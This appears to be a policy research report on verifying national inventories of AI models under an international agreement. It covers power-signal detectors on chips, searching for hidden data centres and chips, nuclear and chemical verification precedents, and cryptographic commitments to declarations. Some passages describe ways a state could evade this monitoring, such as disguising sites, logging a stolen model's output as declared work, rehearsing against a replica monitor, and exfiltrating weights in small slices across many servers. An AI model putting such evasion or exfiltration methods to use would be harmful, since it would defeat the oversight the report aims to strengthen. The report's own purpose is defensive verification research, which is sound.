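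A detector built from examples of training, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, did almost as well in Kimpson's tests when the examples came from the same chip, but was less reliable when they came from elsewhere. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two detectors from their published recordings and applied them to the new ones. The detector built with examples of disguises misclassified all of the prompt-reading as training, while the other missed one of the three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. The two studies used different equipment, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it suggests that a detector can fail on kinds of honest work absent from its examples.

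### Would any of these detectors notice a different model?

To check an inventory, a verifier needs to know whether the model on a chip is the declared one. Kimpson's detector comes closest to testing this, because it checks whether the chip is doing declared work. But every AI job in the study used the same model, so the study doesn't show that the detector could tell a declared model from a stolen one. That model was also small, with only 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than a trillion-weight model.

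A verifier might be able to detect undeclared work on declared chips. The detector easily distinguished reading prompts from writing answers, because arithmetic speed limits reading and memory speed limits writing. A model of a very different size or design might also load the chip differently enough to be detectable.

The detector caught even some hidden training only narrowly. On its scale of how unusual a signal is, the alarm level was 0.629, and the least conspicuous hidden training scored 0.658. An undeclared model writing answers would probably be harder to catch, because two models writing answers should resemble each other more than training resembles inference. The detector also relies on features that Gargiulo and Kulp chose for recognising training, and these ignore the strength of the current. The same model's signal varied from day to day, and the difference between two models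 might be no larger than that. Monitoring an operator that serves dozens of models would be harder still, because the verifier would have to record all of them, and a detector that accepts such varied work is more likely to miss an undeclared model.

The hardest case is a stolen model with the same design as a declared one. A state might declare a published model and secretly run a rival's improved version of it. The chip would do almost the same calculations with slightly different numbers, so its current would probably differ very little.

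Other research suggests that electrical signals contain some information about a model's identity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers recovered a neural network's structure, and in some cases its weights, from the physical signals of the chip running it. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that distinguished families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy by reading detailed counters inside the chip. However, it increased running time by 1,200–5,300%, and a hostile operator could interfere with the counters.

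A first test of whether current can distinguish models would take little work. Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings include ten samples of inference for each of their 17 models, all on the same chip. Someone could train a detector on one model's recordings and see how many of the other 16 models it flags. A harder test, which would need new recordings, would compare a model with fine-tuned and compressed copies of itself.

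## Could a model kept off the inventory be found?

Methods for detecting undeclared work help only if the verifier has access to the chips. A state with a stolen model would more likely run it somewhere the verifier doesn't know about, or store the file without running it. The chance of finding the model depends mostly on whether the state runs it and on how much hardware.

### Stored files and running models

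An outside observer cannot detect a stored weights file, and the file is easy to hide. One version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is 155 GiB and fits on a memory stick. Inspectors could search computers for such a file, but they would first need to know which building to search, and the state could encrypt the file so that it looked like random data.

An inventory can require states to declare every model they hold, but a verifier can at best check which ones they run. Requiring states to declare stored models still has some value, because if a defector proves that a state holds an unlisted model, the state has clearly broken the agreement and can't excuse itself by claiming it never used the model.

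A running model needs chips, electricity, cooling, a building and people, any of which might give it away. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) divides the control of chips into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that states have already hidden. It compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that most attention has gone to monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

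### Tracking chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips come from so few factories that a verifier could plausibly record every new chip. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Inspectors could then follow each chip to a monitored data centre, much as Shavit proposed. If this worked, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement began.

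Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large site would find no AI chips at most of them. Some of those sites also run governments' classified networks.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It attributes about 1.1 million of the untraced chips to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 125,000 servers with eight chips each. They treat that million as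 a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would have states make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power. It doesn't require states to register every chip, because Scher and his colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once states catalogue the larger clusters. The treaty's monitoring rules start at 16 H100s, so a single eight-chip server would fall below that threshold.

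### Searching for hidden data centres

A site with 10,000 H100-class chips usually needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove its 10 megawatts of heat, and these look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites of this size if nobody is hiding them. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

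Electricity records also become less useful as the load shrinks. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out to a power company, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A 100-kilowatt load is hard to pick out among those of millions of commercial customers.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, whose classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that had stolen a model would probably try to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could then rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Even 10,000 chips is a lot to leave off an inventory, since they could run 1,250 copies of an eight-chip model.

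A state might put its chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether 100,000 H100-class chips could train a model there. They think satellites would have the best chance of spotting such a site during construction and maintenance. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and only about 60 ships lay submarine cables. Repairs would be the main obstacle to training. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days.

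Failures would disrupt inference less than training, because a broken server stops only its own copy of the model. Even so, Teague and colleagues think a state would find it easier to build underground or disguise a site as an ordinary industrial building. To hide a handful of servers, a state would need only a locked room in an existing building.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

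Physical searches are weakest for small sites, so finding one would probably depend on people. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to get information from them:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, and ready to use now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents in other treaties | People may lie without the interviewer noticing |
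| National intelligence | Can work without the suspect's cooperation | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

They rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear. The methods rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group, and developing a frontier model takes a large group. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. Stealing a model doesn't require its developers' help, so the people who know about a stolen model might be a few intelligence officers, the technicians who installed it, and its users, who may believe that their own country made it.

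An inventory could make whistleblowing easier. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. A technician who saw the list of declared models could notice that one was missing. Scher suggests modeling rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures would work better in a company than in an intelligence agency, whose staff are used to secrecy and would be unlikely to meet inspectors.

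Interviews have a similar limit, because inspectors must know whom to question. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. But running a finished model takes more common skills, so many more people could be hiding one.

National intelligence agencies have the best chance of finding a small secret site, since they can intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into computers without permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. States with weaker agencies could rely on a rival of the suspect to look for violations, but they might not trust its findings. The suspect also has its own counterintelligence, and a service skilled enough to steal a frontier model could probably keep a small team from revealing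 it.

Inspectors could also use intelligence to decide where to look. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host state had accepted in advance. The chemical weapons treaty lets its members demand short-notice inspections, although none has ever done so.

All three methods may weaken as AI systems take over more of the work, though Baker and colleagues think people may still be needed to lead the organisations and maintain the data centres.

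### Models that only their owner uses

Outsiders can question a model that a company sells and look for its effects on the economy. Scher and Thiergart think this may be enough to estimate roughly how capable the model is. For a model that stays inside one organisation, they suggest relying on spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews.

A hidden model's effects might eventually become visible. Baker and colleagues warn that this might not happen until the violator had caused harm or gained an unfair advantage, and that it might take longer if the violator used the model only for its own AI research. Even then, outsiders would have trouble tracing the effects to the model. A state with good engineers could credit them for a sudden improvement in its software.

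Scher lists several mechanisms, including testing declared models for gains in ability that their developers can't explain. This might expose a state that used a stolen model to improve a declared one, but an honest developer could also struggle to explain every gain. Companies also commonly use new models internally before releasing them. Evidence that a state had an unlisted model would therefore show that its inventory was incomplete, but not that it had stolen anything.

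### How little hardware a stolen model needs

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that states probably couldn't control a model that runs on consumer hardware. Since then, researchers have found ways to run large models on much cheaper machines.

These methods exploit the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only a few blocks of its weights, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, has about 750 billion weights, but each of its 40 layers uses six of 384 experts per token. An operator can therefore keep most of the model in ordinary computer memory, or even on disk, and fetch experts as needed.

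In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran two older DeepSeek models at full quality on one server. It had two ordinary processors and one or two RTX 5090s, graphics cards that NVIDIA sells to consumers. The server generated 21.5 tokens a second, slightly faster than the 20 that cloud services aim for, and at that speed could produce about 1.9 million tokens a day. The researchers designed the system for a few requests at a time, so it could serve a small team but not a large organisation.

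Home computers can now run newer models too. In *Tideway*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a desktop with one RTX 5090 and as little as 32 GiB of system memory, reading the rest of the model from disk. A ready-made desktop with that card and up to 128 GiB of memory costs less than $10,000.

In the most extreme example, Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The model generated 0.21–0.72 tokens a second, or 18,000–62,000 a day, and took more than five minutes to begin answering a 3,764-token prompt. Li had to compress most of the weights to between two and four bits each, and hasn't established how much ability the model lost.

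Scher and Thiergart point out that how efficiently a model runs on consumer hardware may matter, as well as whether it runs at all. If it runs far more slowly there, controls on data-centre chips could still be effective. The laptop is that slow, but the server with consumer cards is not, at least for a small group of users. None of the three studies tested a leading closed model, which might be larger or have a design less suited to consumer hardware.

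| What the state runs in secret | Copies of an eight-chip model | What might reveal it, apart from people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 data-centre chips | 1,250 | Satellite images and power use, unless the state disguises the site |
| 1,000 data-centre chips | 125 | Chip records, and perhaps power use |
| 100 data-centre chips | 12 | Chip records |
| 8 data-centre chips | 1 | Chip records, if they cover every chip |
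| One server with consumer graphics cards | None, but it can run some large models for a few users | Almost nothing |
| Nothing: the state only stores the file | None | Nothing |

*How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from its analysis. Tracking them would mean monitoring equipment that millions of people own, which Scher and Thiergart say could infringe on privacy.

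A stolen model would be easier to find if a state wanted to use it on a large scale. Running thousands of copies for AI research or cyberattacks would take tens of thousands of chips, and hiding those would be expensive and involve many more people. An inventory agreement could therefore require states to declare every model they hold, but provide for verification only of deployments above a certain size. On current evidence, that size would be about 10,000 chips if the verifier relied on satellites, and perhaps much smaller with good chip records.

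Scher and his colleagues consider a similar staged approach in their draft treaty, starting with large clusters and moving to smaller ones as detection improves. They compare it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They warn that this approach would give states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres before the limit came down.

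## How well have declared inventories worked for nuclear material and chemical weapons?

States have declared their nuclear material to the IAEA for decades, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors have been good at checking what states list, but they have taken years to find what states leave out. They have done best at finding omissions where production left records or residues to compare with the declaration, and copying a model leaves far less evidence.

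### Balancing the books on nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, much as a warehouse does of its stock. From time to time it measures what it has and compares the result with the books. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything the plant received or produced, Y is everything that left, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is PB + X − Y − PE.

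Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 600 kg, ships 585 kg and discards 5 kg in waste. According to its books, it should end the year with 410 kg. The operator measures 407 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

That could be theft or measurement error, because weighing and sampling powders and liquids is never exact. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.5% at this kind of plant, or 3 kg on the 600 kg that came in. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would raise the alarm at about 4.9 kg and catch a theft of 8 kg about 85% of the time. At a plant handling 2,000 kg a year, the expected error would be 10 kg, and they would catch the same theft only about 20% of the time. This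 is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

For items that inspectors can count, such as complete fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. A dishonest state can still make its accounts balance. The glossary's examples include overstating shipments, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another site during inspections.

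The balance covers only material that a state has declared. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker found that the IAEA's original system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system, partly by making it easier to inspect suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure since, although a successful violation might have gone undetected.

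Even the declared stocks are uncertain. *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) puts the uncertainty in the world total at enough material for many thousands of weapons. States with nuclear weapons hold much of this material in military programmes, outside the accounts that other states must submit. An AI inventory would be most useful if it covered the strongest powers, which nuclear accounting covers least.

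### South Africa: reconstructing fifteen years of production

South Africa signed its agreement with the IAEA in September 1991 and submitted its inventory in October. The inventory included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

Inspectors first tried to account for all the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant divides uranium into an enriched product and depleted leftovers without creating or destroying uranium-235, so the amount going in should equal the amount coming out. But according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the amounts didn't match at either enrichment plant. The operator had measured the enriched product carefully, but not the leftovers, which it considered nearly worthless.

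The inspectors therefore estimated how much the main plant could have produced. South Africa had kept fifteen years of records, though the rules required only five. They included data on equipment breakdowns, the uranium fed into the plant and, for some years, electricity use. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory, inspectors recall reconstructing the plant's history with hand calculators. To check for forgery, they sent samples of the records to forensic experts in several countries, who dated the ink. The inspector who estimated the output told PNNL that he did so before learning what South Africa had declared, so he could not have adjusted his figure to match.

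The 1992 report found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. The team had also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert with two nuclear test shafts dug in the 1970s. The inspectors saw a shed with a concrete ramp there but found no evidence of nuclear testing. South African officials told them the air force used the shed for storage. In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons.

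South Africa had finished six bombs and part of a seventh. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how the country melted down their uranium and returned it to the civilian stock ten days before signing its safeguards agreement. The declared inventory therefore included the uranium from the bombs and omitted only its earlier use in them. One inspector said the IAEA would have had to raise the matter anyway, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need.

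By September 1993, after 22 missions, the inspectors had resolved most of the discrepancy at the main plant and concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have made. They still had to explain the gap at the second plant. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states with no sign of undeclared material.

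South Africa was an unusually favourable case. It had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, so it let inspectors go wherever they asked and introduced them to people who had run the plant.

### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea submitted its inventory on 4 May 1992, and inspections began that month. It declared less than 100 grams of plutonium. According to a UN page on the IAEA's history, North Korea said all of this came from damaged fuel rods, which it had reprocessed in a single operation in 1990.

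Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium, which leaves liquid waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have matching mixtures of isotopes. Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and waste, and the mixtures didn't match. The analysis also showed that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. The IAEA concluded in a statement that some undeclared plutonium must exist, but it couldn't tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

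The IAEA asked to visit two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency invoked its power to demand a special inspection. The next month, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The formal demand came only nine months after North Korea's declaration, but it did not get inspectors into the sites.

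In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the fuel from its reactor. Inspectors wanted to measure selected rods to work out how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and therefore whether North Korea had previously removed any. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, warned that the chance to do so would be gone within days.

Inspectors could tell from the samples that North Korea's declaration was wrong without having to find the missing plutonium, because North Korea could not make plutonium without also making waste. This is the result an inventory of AI models would most need to reproduce.

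### Syria: twenty amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus that reportedly killed more than 1,000 people. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW confirmed that Syria had dismantled the declared production facilities. The OPCW had vouched only for what Syria had declared, though some people concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

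Bashar al-Assad's government amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW. By June 2025, six months after rebels overthrew him, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still unresolved, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The new government agreed to help. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 sites and that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

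In May 2026, inspectors visited some of the undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW began sending monthly reports to its governing council in 2013 and was still doing so that month, with *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was unreliable. But each time they found a problem, the government could revise its account to cover that problem and admit nothing more. The searches that found the weapons came only after a change of government. Syria had kept physical objects, some of them probably bulky, hidden for more than twelve years, and a weights file would be much easier to hide.

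### Committing to a list before revealing it

States often refuse to make full declarations because they fear how others will use them. The United States asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear sites, which could also have served as a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit to its whole list at the start and reveal the entries one at a time. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) describes an earlier version for warhead stockpiles.

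Suppose a state has four sites. It writes and hashes an entry for each. It then hashes the results for sites 1 and 2 together, does the same for sites 3 and 4, and hashes those two results into a single top hash, which it gives to the verifier. To reveal site 4 later, the state supplies that entry, the hash of site 3 and the joint hash of sites 1 and 2. The verifier uses them to recompute the top hash, which will not match if the state has changed the entry for site 4. The verifier learns nothing about the other three sites.

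The full design for North Korea works as follows:

1. The state lays a grid over its map, with points about a mile apart. This gives 151,200 points, although North Korea probably has only 100–200 sites to declare.
2. It writes an entry for every point, including the empty ones, so that nobody can tell how many sites there are. Each entry includes a secret random number, which stops the verifier from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash. It also includes a random number from the verifier, which proves that the entry is recent.
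3. It combines all the entries into one top hash, in 18 rounds of pairing, and hands that over.
4. As negotiations progress, it reveals sites one at a time, and inspectors visit them. It can reveal a site's location and type first, and the number of warheads there later.
5. If the verifier suspects an undeclared site, it names the place. The state must then open the entry for that point. If the entry is empty, inspectors visit to confirm that nothing is there.

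The last step tests whether the list is complete. The state can't know which sites the other side's spies have found, so it risks being caught for every site it leaves out. It also can't do what Syria did and quietly change its declaration to match what inspectors found, because the top hash fixes what it originally declared. The state could issue a new top hash at regular intervals, each including the previous one, binding it to its whole history of declarations.

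Others have since built on the idea of committing to secret declarations. Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, so that a state could show that its warheads were within a treaty's limits without revealing the details. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that even without a treaty, a state could use a cryptographically protected declaration to show that some of its missile silos were empty.

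The escrow would have to identify AI models by something other than location, most obviously by hash, because a model has no fixed place on a map. State A could submit the hash of its own model and ask state B to prove whether that hash was on B's list. An entry for every possible hash would make the list far too long, but Philippe and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that avoid this. The larger problem is that an altered copy has a different hash. Inspectors can also visit a point on a map that B has declared empty, but proof that a model is not on B's list would give them no place to inspect.

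Keeping the map and having each entry list the models at one data centre would probably work better. Inspectors could then choose a building, ask for its entry and compare it with what the servers were running.

### Where the comparison with physical stocks fails

The balance equation assumes that material can't be in two places at once. Suppose state A has three copies of a model on its servers, makes one more and deletes one. Its books and servers both show three copies. If state B's spies then copy the file, A still has three. B declared no copies and doesn't report the stolen one, so its books balance too.

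If B had stolen 8 kg of plutonium instead, A's stock would be 8 kg short, though measurement error might hide the loss at a large plant. Copying weights leaves the owner's stock unchanged, so no one could detect the theft from the owner's accounts.

| | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's stock after a theft | Falls by the amount stolen | Stays the same |
| How much matters | About 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | One copy |
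| Accuracy of a count | Within 0.2–1% at most processing plants | Exact for unaltered files |
| Time needed to use it | From about a week for metal to a year for low-enriched uranium | Probably hours |
| Evidence of production | Waste, contamination and plant records | Training records, which a thief doesn't have |

The IAEA decides how often to inspect nuclear material by how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. For plutonium in used reactor fuel, that is one to three months, so inspectors can visit every few months and still hope to catch a theft in time. A state could copy an AI model and start using it the same day, so no realistic schedule of visits could give warning, and monitoring would have to be continuous. Investigations are also slow. Confirming South Africa's main uranium figures took two years, even with its full cooperation, and an AI model would probably be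 out of date by then.

Evidence of production is the hardest part of nuclear verification to replace for AI. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, and that obtaining them is the hardest part of making a bomb. Inspectors in South Africa could estimate how much a plant had made because enriching uranium takes equipment, feedstock, electricity and time. An AI verifier could similarly use chip purchases and electricity bills to estimate how much training a developer could have done, then check whether its declared models account for that much. A large gap might mean that the developer had trained a model and not declared it. But this method can't find a stolen model, because the thief did not train it and the thief's records would show no gap.

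In one respect, models are easier to account for than bulk nuclear material such as powder. Each model is a separate item, like a fuel assembly, and either is or isn't on the list. If inspectors found an unlisted model running on a server, the state could not blame measurement error. It could only claim that the model was a permitted variant of a listed one, and the verifier could test that claim by comparing the weights.

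### What an AI inventory could borrow

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She rates them on whether they are technically, institutionally and politically feasible and on how soon they could be ready, and discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating |
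|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and other public sources | A similar public database on models and chips | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what treaties require | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
| List of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

Her equivalent of the nuclear inventory lists chips, processors, storage and cooling equipment, but no models. That fits the argument above, since hardware, unlike weights, behaves like a physical stock. She rates it low because no international body has the power to demand such a list, not because it would be technically difficult. The ratings are her own judgements, and nobody has tried the tools on AI.

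Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works because the agency compares what the state reports, what inspectors measure, and what others find out. She recommends the same comparison for AI. Public sources would reveal little about a secret copy of a stolen model, but they might show chip purchases or new buildings that a state had not declared.

The three historical cases suggest that an opening declaration needs support from older records. South Africa's older records survived only by luck, so an agreement on AI should make operators preserve records of training, chip purchases and file transfers from before it took effect. Forgery is a bigger problem for AI because inspectors can't date digital logs by their ink. One of the IAEA's inspectors trusted South Africa's records partly because the personal quirks of the people who kept them seemed impossible to fake, but an AI system might now be able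 to fake them. States could reduce the risk by exchanging hashes of their existing logs early in the negotiations, before they knew what inspectors would look for. As with South Africa, the verifier should make its own estimate before it sees the declared figure.

Agreements should also set out what happens if a state refuses access. North Korea refused after samples had contradicted its declaration, which made an innocent explanation much less likely. Still, the refusal didn't show how much plutonium it had, and a state may have other reasons to keep inspectors out of a military site. An agreement could give a state a fixed number of days to admit inspectors or offer another way to settle the question, and treat a refusal after that as a violation.

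Agreeing to an inspection would be less reassuring for AI than it was for nuclear sites. North Korea could not easily have removed its nuclear waste before inspectors arrived, but a state can wipe a server in minutes before admitting inspectors. Inspectors would therefore need evidence from before the visit. If the operator had already handed over hashes of its logs and the verifier had its own power readings, the operator would still have to account for what the chips had been doing the previous week, even after wiping the server.

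## Does the inventory work only if the theft has been detected first?

An inventory can expose a stolen model before its owner notices the theft, provided the thief runs the model on monitored chips or declares it as the thief's own work. If the thief uses hidden chips, inspectors usually need a lead, and discovery of the theft may be the only one they get.

### The argument for dependence

The argument that an inventory can't work until someone has detected the theft has three steps:

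1. A state that has stolen a model won't declare it, because an honest entry would be a confession.
2. A verifier can find an undeclared model only if somebody tells it what to look for.
3. The party with most reason to tell it is the victim, who has nothing to report until it notices the theft.

If all three are true, a theft that nobody has noticed stays invisible.

A thief might not declare a stolen model, or could declare it and lie about where it came from.

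Whether a verifier needs to know what to look for depends on the kind of list. Suppose inspectors compare the weights on state B's chips with a denylist of hashes of models that their owners have reported stolen. If B has copied a model from state A and A hasn't noticed, the hash isn't on the list and B passes. Much research on model theft also assumes that the owner already has a suspect. *LiteGuard* (2026), which presents a test for pirated models, has the owner begin testing only after identifying one.

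With an allowlist, by contrast, the verifier doesn't need to detect the theft first. If B's list contains only M1 and M2, anything else on B's monitored chips is a violation, whoever made it and however B got it. As with Cankaya's draft, this works against an exact copy of an approved model only if each state has its own list.

A denylist could also work without a report of theft if it covered every registered model and barred everyone but the owner from running each model. The owner would have to tell the verifier what its models look like, but would not need to know that somebody had copied one.

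A thief has four main options if it wants to use the model:

| What B does with A's model | What might catch it | Must A know of the theft? | Must A have registered the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it unlisted on monitored chips | An allowlist, with recomputation and compute accounting | No | No, except to identify the owner |
| Runs it on hidden chips | Chip records, whistleblowers or spies | No, but it helps a great deal | No |
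| Lists an exact copy as home-made | Comparing hashes across inventories, or asking for training records | No | Yes for the comparison, no for the records |
| Alters it, then lists it as home-made | Comparing weights across inventories, or asking for training records | No | Yes for the comparison, no for the records |

### An unlisted model on monitored chips

Suppose B runs A's model in a data centre under inspection. The rules might resemble *Article VII*, a draft treaty article on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that opposes building superintelligent AI. Under it, operators would declare what their chips were doing, inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic, and an international body could rerun declared work at its own facility.

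B could log the stolen model's answers as M1's, but M1 wouldn't reproduce them when the verifier reran the work. If B left them out of the log, the verifier would look for unexplained chip time and traffic. Neither check uses any information about A's model, so both can succeed before A notices the theft. But the checks are imprecise, and a small error in a large data centre's accounts could still hide dozens of copies of the stolen model.

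The verifier's chance of catching a violation grows over time. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to appear compliant has to evade detection every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. If B had a 1% chance of being caught on any given day, the chance would reach about 60% after 90 days and 97% after a year. That assumes the days are independent, which may be too optimistic. Cankaya also points out that an operator can build a replica of the monitoring system and secretly test ways around it. A method that worked reliably on the replica would probably keep working against the real system, so extra days would add little.

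If the verifier does catch B, it learns only that B ran a model that wasn't on B's declared list. B might have stolen the model, trained it in secret, or downloaded it and neglected to declare it, and all three break the rule. To find out whose model it is, the verifier would have to compare its weights with those that other parties had registered, and A might first learn of the theft from that comparison.

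### A copy on hidden chips

B's list can't be enforced on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Restricting nearly all the world's AI chips to running approved models would solve this problem, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that the technology is two to six years away and doubt that it could give strong guarantees.

Inspectors who stumbled on a hidden server would have found a violation whether or not A knew about the theft. But they are unlikely to find one by chance, which is the strongest argument that the inventory depends on detecting the theft first. Without a report from A, the verifier is looking for a machine that could be anywhere. If A has noticed the theft, it may know roughly when the copy was taken, which accounts the intruders used and which state they probably worked for. Its intelligence service can then concentrate on a few organisations. Even so, A might identify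 the thief and never find the server.

Whether A notices depends partly on how quickly the weights leave. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and sends out one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, and the theft could be over before anyone responds. Leaks that take days or weeks give the owner time to step in, and those that take months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. Even late discovery is useful for an inventory, because an owner who finds the leak a week afterwards can still warn the verifier, though it can't get the weights back.

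### Comparing one state's inventory with another's

B might prefer to list the stolen model as its own work. It could then run the model openly on all its monitored chips, and checks on those chips would find nothing wrong, because the listed model would be doing what B declared.

One remedy is to compare the inventories with each other:

1. Each party submits a dated hash of every version it runs, including internal ones.
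2. A body that all parties trust sets aside the hashes of published models, since many parties will hold the same ones.
3. It compares each new entry with every other party's entries.
4. If two parties list the same file and neither has declared that it got the file from the other, it asks both to explain.

*FIT-Print* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for companies. A developer registers its model and a fingerprint with a trusted third party, which records the date. If two parties both show that a model matches their fingerprint, the later registration is invalid. In that scheme, the owner requests the check once someone has reused its model, whereas under an inventory the comparison could run automatically on every new entry.

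A only has to register the model. It doesn't have to suspect anyone, and it could first learn of the theft from a match. This also gives A a selfish reason to keep its inventory complete, since the comparison can't protect a model A has left out. Military models are the most likely to be missing, and they may be the ones a rival most wants to steal.

B could try to register first. If its spies took the weights on the day A finished training and B submitted the hash that night, the dates would suggest that A had copied B. Cankaya's proposal that developers commit to each checkpoint during training would help, because A would have dated commitments to earlier versions and B would have a commitment only to the final one.

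### When the thief alters the model first

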